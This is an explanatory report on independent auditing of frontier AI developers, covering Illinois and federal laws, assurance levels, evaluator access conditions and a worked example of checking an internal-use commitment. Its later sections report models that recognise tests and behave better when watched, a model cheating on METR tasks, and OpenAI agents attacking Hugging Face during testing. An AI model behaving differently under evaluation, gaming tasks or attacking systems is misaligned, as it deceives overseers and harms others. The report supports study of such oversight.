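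OpenAI's November agreements show how much the accord leaves to the company's discretion. OpenAI counted even Goodfire's work towards the accord, though it is closer to consulting, and nobody can sue the company for doing too little. The accord might still have some indirect legal force, because a company that falsely told the public it had kept the pledge could face a claim for deceptive conduct, as OpenAI now does in California over its assurances about testing.

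An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a separate, voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Without the framework's rules, outsiders cannot tell what a company has agreed to. Government reviewers may have good reasons to keep details of a dangerous capability confidential, but those reasons do not apply to the rules of the review.

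### The company's framework or a public standard

Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release a model that gives some help with biological weapons, as long as the company monitors how people use it. An Illinois auditor would check whether the monitoring took place. If it did, the company would pass, even if the auditor thought it should not have released the model.

A company can also change its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause training. Illinois, like California, allows this, so an auditor would judge the company by its new promises from then on.

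An audit against a company's own framework is still useful. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an Illinois auditor would have seen OpenAI's evidence and had to choose a reading of the ambiguous passage and explain any deviation in a signed report. Companies expecting such an audit might write clearer frameworks, or they might write vaguer, less demanding ones that are easier to comply with.

The FRONTIER Act would require continuing assessments of whether a very large developer's framework adequately mitigates catastrophic risk, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. A company could therefore follow its own framework perfectly and still fail the assessment. The AI Act also sets a public standard, since it requires developers to reduce systemic risks whatever their own policies say.

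Neither law can define "adequate" precisely by itself. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted this model of verification, considers that an advantage because the technology changes faster than legislation. It wants competing verifiers to improve their methods, and the government to revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice. But if developers can choose among verifiers, some verifiers may win business by accepting weaker safeguards, and the government might discover this only after an accident. The threat of losing a licence deters this only if officials regularly check the verifiers' work.

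The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). An under secretary would license and oversee the verifiers. Breaking the bill's rules on transparency and incident reports would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company that withheld a required report for 30 days could therefore owe up to $30 million, ten times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

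The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom supports the measure but wants the government to have more ways to make a company fix a gap before that point. The limited options for earlier action are a weakness, because a verifier will more often find a monitoring system that misses some attacks than an imminent catastrophe.

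Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. In September 2026 it was still before two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

### Objections to mandatory audits

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, because these laws apply only to rich companies. Even if an AI audit cost as much as a typical corporate monitorship, which Gallo and colleagues estimate at roughly $12 million to $19 million a year, it would take 2 to 4 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company Illinois covers, and a far smaller share of OpenAI's or Google's. An annual audit should be cheaper than a monitor who stays all year. The more serious burden is on the company's own safety staff, who would have to spend time explaining their work to several sets of auditors. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where it can.

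The shortage of qualified auditors is a bigger problem. The METR team embedded at Anthropic has only six people. An organisation that is good at testing models may also have little experience of auditing a company's controls. Accounting firms have the opposite weakness. Illinois lets a firm qualify by employing or contracting with specialists in frontier safety, which should help accountants enter the field. Supporters such as Fathom expect a market to grow once there is steady demand.

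The supply of auditors may not grow in time for the Illinois audits, which begin on the day California's criteria for expert auditors are due and a year before California opens its registry. Unlike the EU Code, the Illinois law has no exception for developers that cannot find an auditor, and those that go without one can be fined. Some developers will probably hire whoever is available and the first reports will probably be thin, which is a reason to treat them cautiously. But delaying the audit requirement would also delay the demand that is supposed to produce better auditors.

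Giving more outsiders access to a developer's systems increases the risk of theft. Illinois addresses this with on-site reading, confidentiality rules and redaction, which deal with most of the risk but weaken the audit somewhat. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan for outside reviews, so the industry does not uniformly oppose them.

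The most politically powerful objection is that companies will face a different law in every state. Levi and colleagues say Illinois adds to an emerging patchwork, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who leads the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent such a patchwork. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine finds in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of those in California and New York. A developer that complies in one state has already done much of the work for the others. Illinois's main addition is the audit requirement, and no other state yet has a conflicting one.

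Illinois's emergency management agency can also designate federal rules as equivalent to the state's, which lets developers satisfy state law by following the federal rules. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. The White House Accord would presumably not qualify, because it imposes no requirements.

Congress could instead override the states. In June 2026 a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, proposed auditing the leading developers twice a year and freezing state laws about AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

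According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on auditing AI developers but leave states their powers over consumer protection and children's safety. Because its federal assessments would cover only "very large" developers, a company large enough to need an audit under Illinois law but below the federal threshold could face no required outside check. Congress could avoid this by letting state audit rules still apply to any developer the federal assessments don't cover.

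## What would independent verification of an AI safety commitment require?

Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but its law does not specify how an auditor should establish that a company kept its commitments. Researchers and evaluators published several proposals for this in 2026, all of which would give outsiders non-public records and a way to report their findings publicly. To verify even a simple promise, evaluators would also need to know that the company had handed over all the relevant records. The announced terms of the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes give them no dependable way to check this.

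### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, a large group led by Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An audit's level indicates how thoroughly the auditors checked and which mistakes or deceptions they could have missed.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they can find | What they can miss |
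|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Replies from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
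| 3: high | Several years | Every model in full; all relevant staff; any process; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring tools or hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus logs that reveal tampering and short-notice inspections of sites | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

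A level 1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. After three weeks of testing, the auditor might report "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", though a more skilful test could have found some. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and can confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. An auditor could claim to know about every major training run and deployment only at level 3.

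Brundage and his co-authors recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. These are guesses by people who want such audits to happen, some of whom work for organisations that would carry them out.

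The group wants auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer may guard its public chatbot well while its engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. It may also loosen a safety filter the day after the audit ends.

By these definitions, METR's team at Anthropic seems to fall between levels 2 and 3, because level 3 requires full access to the models, but Anthropic withholds their architecture.

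### The Forum's terms and Apollo's claims

Six days after the chief executives' pledges in September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations put their names to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). This open letter set five conditions:

1. Developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find. Evaluators should keep full editorial control.
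2. A developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them publicise disagreements with one another and with its own staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests such as security and customers' privacy.
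4. Evaluators should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if they reach unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk candidly to staff one to one.

Apollo Research published its own principles on 30 September, describing them as a framework centred on "claim-based, publicly reported assessments". The developer or evaluator states a claim that evidence could contradict, such as that training did not reward a model for undermining its controls. The evaluators then look for evidence for and against it and publish whether it holds. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will test four such claims.

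In a separate post, Apollo Research argues that the evidence should come from the whole of a model's development. It proposes that outsiders routinely assess training runs, including what the training rewarded and how the developer responded to warning signs. It says tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier.

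These proposals mostly complement each other. Apollo's design helps evaluators decide what to test, the Forum's conditions would protect them while they test it, and readers could use an assurance level to judge how far to trust the result. The proposals also involve some of the same people. Brundage and several of his co-authors signed the Forum's letter, and the co-authors include staff from METR and Apollo.

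The Forum would let a developer pay an evaluator if the payment did not depend on the findings, while Brundage's group would require someone else to pay at assurance level 3. They also differ in how much they trust the developer. The Forum asks for employee-level access from the start but has no specific method for discovering what a company has hidden, whereas Brundage's group designed its two highest levels for a company that might be lying.

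### Taking one commitment through the process

Suppose a developer promises that "no model is used internally before its dangerous-capability tests are complete". Internal use matters because an AI agent may be able to reach the company's code and servers, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

The commitment needs more precise wording before anyone can verify it. Developers save many checkpoints during training, so it should specify whether each one counts as a model. It should also exempt the tests, since running them is an internal use. "Complete" should mean that a named person has reviewed the results of every test on a published list. Otherwise, a company could run one quick test and claim that testing was complete.

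Even with better wording, the promise requires only that the company complete the tests, whatever they find. A developer could learn that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, give it to every engineer that afternoon, and still keep the promise. The promise also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Evaluators should point out such gaps even when the company has kept its word.

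To check the promise, they would need:

- an inventory of every saved model version, each with a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file that changes if the file does
- server logs showing which version ran, when, and for whom
- the raw test results, with their dates, settings and the fingerprint of the version tested
- every approval of internal use, including exceptions
- records of how the company used its computing power

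The basic check is whether staff or agents outside the test environment first used a version after the review of its test results. Comparing version fingerprints would expose a company that tested one version and used another. Software can make this comparison each time the company makes a version available for internal use.

A developer can run a test on the right date and still run it carelessly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "confirmatory" assessments in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). In these, outsiders examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. For some models, evaluators should also rerun the tests.

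### Finding what is missing from the records

Comparing dates will not find a deployment that is missing from the logs, so evaluators need to work from sources other than the company's list of deployments. They can ask what a group of chips was running on a given day, or search the inventory for code names that appear in staff messages. The company needs to explain any model found this way that is not on its list.

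Brundage and his co-authors suggest further checks for the highest levels of assurance. Auditors could sample logs at random and compare the company's public documents with its private ones. Employees could have a protected way to report omissions, and even be offered a bounty. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

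The logs also need protection against editing. PG&E's monitor found trees that company records wrongly listed as dealt with. An engineer with the right permissions could change the date of a test in seconds. The company could send a copy of each day's logs, or just their digital fingerprints, to an outside custodian, so that any later change would show.

Interviews can reveal things that nobody recorded. The engineers who run the servers know when a model became available, and the testers know whether anyone told them to hurry. Evaluators should also question ordinary users of internal models, chosen at random from the staff directory. "When did you first use this model?" is a better question than "Does the company follow its policy?", because evaluators can check the answer against the logs.

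These conversations have to be private. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that his former colleagues were "afraid to speak", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account.

### What a sample of 300 can show

Comparing dates is quick, but someone has to read the test records to judge whether staff did the tests properly. A company may have thousands of deployments, so evaluators would probably read a sample of the records.

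If 1 per cent of deployments broke the rule, each deployment chosen at random would have a 99 per cent chance of complying, and the chance that all 300 complied would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The evaluators would therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Share of deployments that broke the rule | 100 checked | 300 checked | 1,000 checked |
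|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

A clean sample of 300 is good evidence that breaches are uncommon, but it cannot show that there were none. Among 10,000 deployments, almost 100 could have broken the rule. The calculation also assumes that evaluators recognise every breach they examine. If they recognise only half, their chance of finding at least one when 1 per cent of deployments break the rule falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

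The 95 per cent figure is valid only if the evaluators draw the 300 deployments at random from a complete list. If the company chooses them, or edits the list beforehand, it can leave out every deployment it knows to be a problem. The company should therefore hand over a complete, locked list before the evaluators draw their sample.

Random selection also gives a small variant of an old model the same chance of being checked as the company's most powerful system. It would be better to check every deployment of the most capable models and sample the rest.

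### Publishing the result and responding to a breach

The published report should give the exact wording of the commitment, the period covered, the number of deployments, how the evaluators chose their sample and how many breaches they found. It should also list what they asked for and did not get. Readers of an audit also need to know which claim a test was meant to support and how the evaluators checked that the result was valid, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends specifying in reports on tests of the company's models.

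The company and the evaluators should agree in advance on what happens after a breach. At a minimum, staff would stop using the model until the tests were complete, and the evaluators would examine every other deployment by the same team. The board and the regulator would hear about the breach within a fixed number of days. A company that reported its own mistake promptly could expect a lighter response than one that hid it. If the promise is part of the company's published safety framework, breaking it could also lead to a civil penalty in California.

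This commitment is hard to verify because "no model is used" covers the whole company. A level 2 audit could show that the sampled deployments followed the rule, but auditors would need at least level 3 to rule out hidden deployments, which Brundage's group considered very difficult in January 2026. For now, an evaluator could honestly report only on the deployments it could identify.

### Models that recognise a test

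An AI model, unlike a boiler, may behave differently when it is being inspected. Apollo Research found references to being evaluated in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 in 2.3 per cent of samples, and in that of o4-mini in 0.9 per cent. After training meant to stop the models from acting covertly against instructions, they misbehaved less, but these references rose to 4.5 and 5.5 per cent respectively. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

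Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported a rate of 20.6 per cent in an experimental model. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, also described experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers lowered a model's awareness of being evaluated and decreased when they raised it. This is more worrying than the percentages, because it suggests that a model which recognises a test looks safer than it is.

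A later test of GPT-5.5 gave mixed evidence. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising a test in 52 per cent of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. These figures come from different kinds of test, so they cannot show how fast the problem is growing.

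Counting what a model writes also misses anything it recognises without writing it down. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to detect and counteract this. If evaluators have neither that access nor records of ordinary use like those Apollo will examine at OpenAI, a developer could complete every dangerous-capability test on time and still underestimate the danger.

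### Short-lived findings and a small field

An audit of an AI system can go out of date in days, because the company may give the model a new tool, relax a filter or change its instructions without changing the model itself. Brundage and his co-authors want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes. They would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for the rest.

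Tests are also a poor guide to what a model will do in real use. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut this to about six after reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks. Tests can underestimate models too. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use ten times as much text in a hacking test, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. OpenAI cites both cases in its guidance to evaluators.

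AI agents are even harder to judge, because evaluators need to examine everything an agent did on the way to its result. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to use other AI agents to search the records for harmful actions. The investigators acknowledged that this method had its own limits and biases.

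Evaluators seldom have enough time to deal with these problems. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its public release but got only four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, indicates that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power".

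One reason is that the field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, estimates that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees.

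Prohibiting financial interests and disclosing other ties makes more sense than banning all ties, which would disqualify many of the best evaluators. Apollo Research already removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. A second team with different ties could also repeat part of the work to help expose favouritism that disclosure alone would miss.

### Paying evaluators from a common pool

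The AI industry could also make evaluators' income depend less on developers' approval. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated that this would be $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

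Even $10 million would pay for several level 2 audits at the price Brundage's group estimated, so the money looks adequate. The pollution audits in Gujarat are encouraging evidence for a central fund, but the researchers there also assigned auditors at random and repeated some of their measurements. A fund for AI evaluators should do both.

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money. This would get the fund started quickly, but companies that join voluntarily can leave after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would be safer, though it would need legislation. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period, which will be difficult while so few organisations can do the work.

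A common fund would protect evaluators' income but not their access to models, which contracts or laws would have to guarantee separately.

For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly to do evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, which conflicts with the Forum's first condition. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. This would avoid direct payment, but donors would then pay to check a very rich company.

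### Checks that need less trust

Some proposals would rely less on what a company tells its evaluators and more on evidence from its computer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys these methods for use between rival governments, but many would also work within one country.

One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do and lets a verifier check the record, for instance by rerunning part of the work. A company with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the verifier can account for all but 100,000 of those, the company cannot have hidden a training run on those chips that needed a million.

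Hidden use of a finished model is much harder to catch through compute accounting. A small team might run an untested model on eight chips for the whole 90 days and use only 17,280 chip-hours, which would easily fit into the unexplained remainder. For the promise about internal use, compute accounting is therefore best at showing that no large model is missing from the inventory. Monitors would need server logs and interviews to detect hidden use.

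A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. It could help prove that the model in use is the one that was tested. Brundage's group reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried similar technology, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research. They added that physical access, such as data centre inspections, could often replace the missing technology, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes were likely to be effective. Developers could adopt those low-tech measures now.

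### False comfort, leaked secrets and delay

A favourable report might persuade the public that a model is safe when the evaluators could not have known whether it was. In early guidance, the UK AI Security Institute considered the science too new for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. More recently, Redwood Research, which studies AI risks, published an argument that there is not yet strong evidence that current tests can tell whether models are pursuing unintended goals. Such evidence could come from planting misbehaviour in a model to see whether the tests detect it, or from checking whether the model is capable of fooling them, but the argument finds both kinds weak so far.

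This is a good reason for evaluators not to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker reason not to check whether the company kept a promise. For example, evaluators can use dates to determine whether someone used a model before its tests were complete, even if the tests are crude.

The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a more political objection. It argues that evaluations make sense only where regulations require them and force companies to act on bad results, and that they draw effort away from passing such regulations. The first argument was weakening by late 2026, as the Illinois law and the European Commission's testing powers show. The second is hard to test. Voluntary programmes may satisfy politicians who would otherwise legislate, but METR's findings about Anthropic have also given supporters of regulation better evidence.

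Giving outsiders access to model weights or training methods creates a real risk of leaks. Illinois allows on-site reading and confidentiality rules, and companies can also divide the most sensitive material among different evaluators. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar rules. Checking the promise about internal use would mostly require dates, fingerprints and logs, which are much less valuable to a competitor than the weights.

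Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators may also need to keep their test questions private. A developer that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them. The two sides therefore need a testing environment where neither can see the other's secrets, which the sealed areas of chips may eventually provide.

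Audits can also delay useful work, since 20 business days is a long wait for a company that expects a competitor to release a model next week. Evaluators who follow a model through training can do some of the work early, and they can check logs afterwards without causing delay. But good tests of a finished model still take time, and a developer that promises to complete them before using the model has already accepted some delay. If staff urgently need an untested model, for example to repair a security flaw, the rule can allow a recorded exception that the evaluators review later.

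### How the current programmes measure up

The table rates the two embedded-evaluator programmes based on their terms as known by early December 2026, before either had published a report. The first five rows are the Forum's conditions, and the last three come from the worked example.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Mixed: METR takes no payment, but Accenture has other business with Anthropic | Mixed: Goodfire's role is close to consulting |
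| Several organisations | Partly met: only METR has the deepest access | Largely met: four organisations with different tasks |
| Freedom to publish | Strong on paper: no veto for METR, and narrow redactions | Partial: Apollo can publish conclusions, but OpenAI can remove evidence |
| Protection from retaliation | Partial: METR has its own funding but needs continued access | Weak: a four-month pilot that OpenAI need not renew |
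| Employee-level access | Mostly met for METR, except for model architecture | Not met for Apollo: approved staff and agreed models only |
| Evaluators choose what to examine | Largely met for METR, with only six people to do it | Limited: METR can choose, but within one training run |
| A way to detect missing records | Partial: METR's staff contacts help, but no full compute accounting announced | Weak: mainly OpenAI's promise not to hide unfavourable data |
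| A consequence for a breach | Publicity, unless a regulator acts | Publicity, unless a regulator acts |
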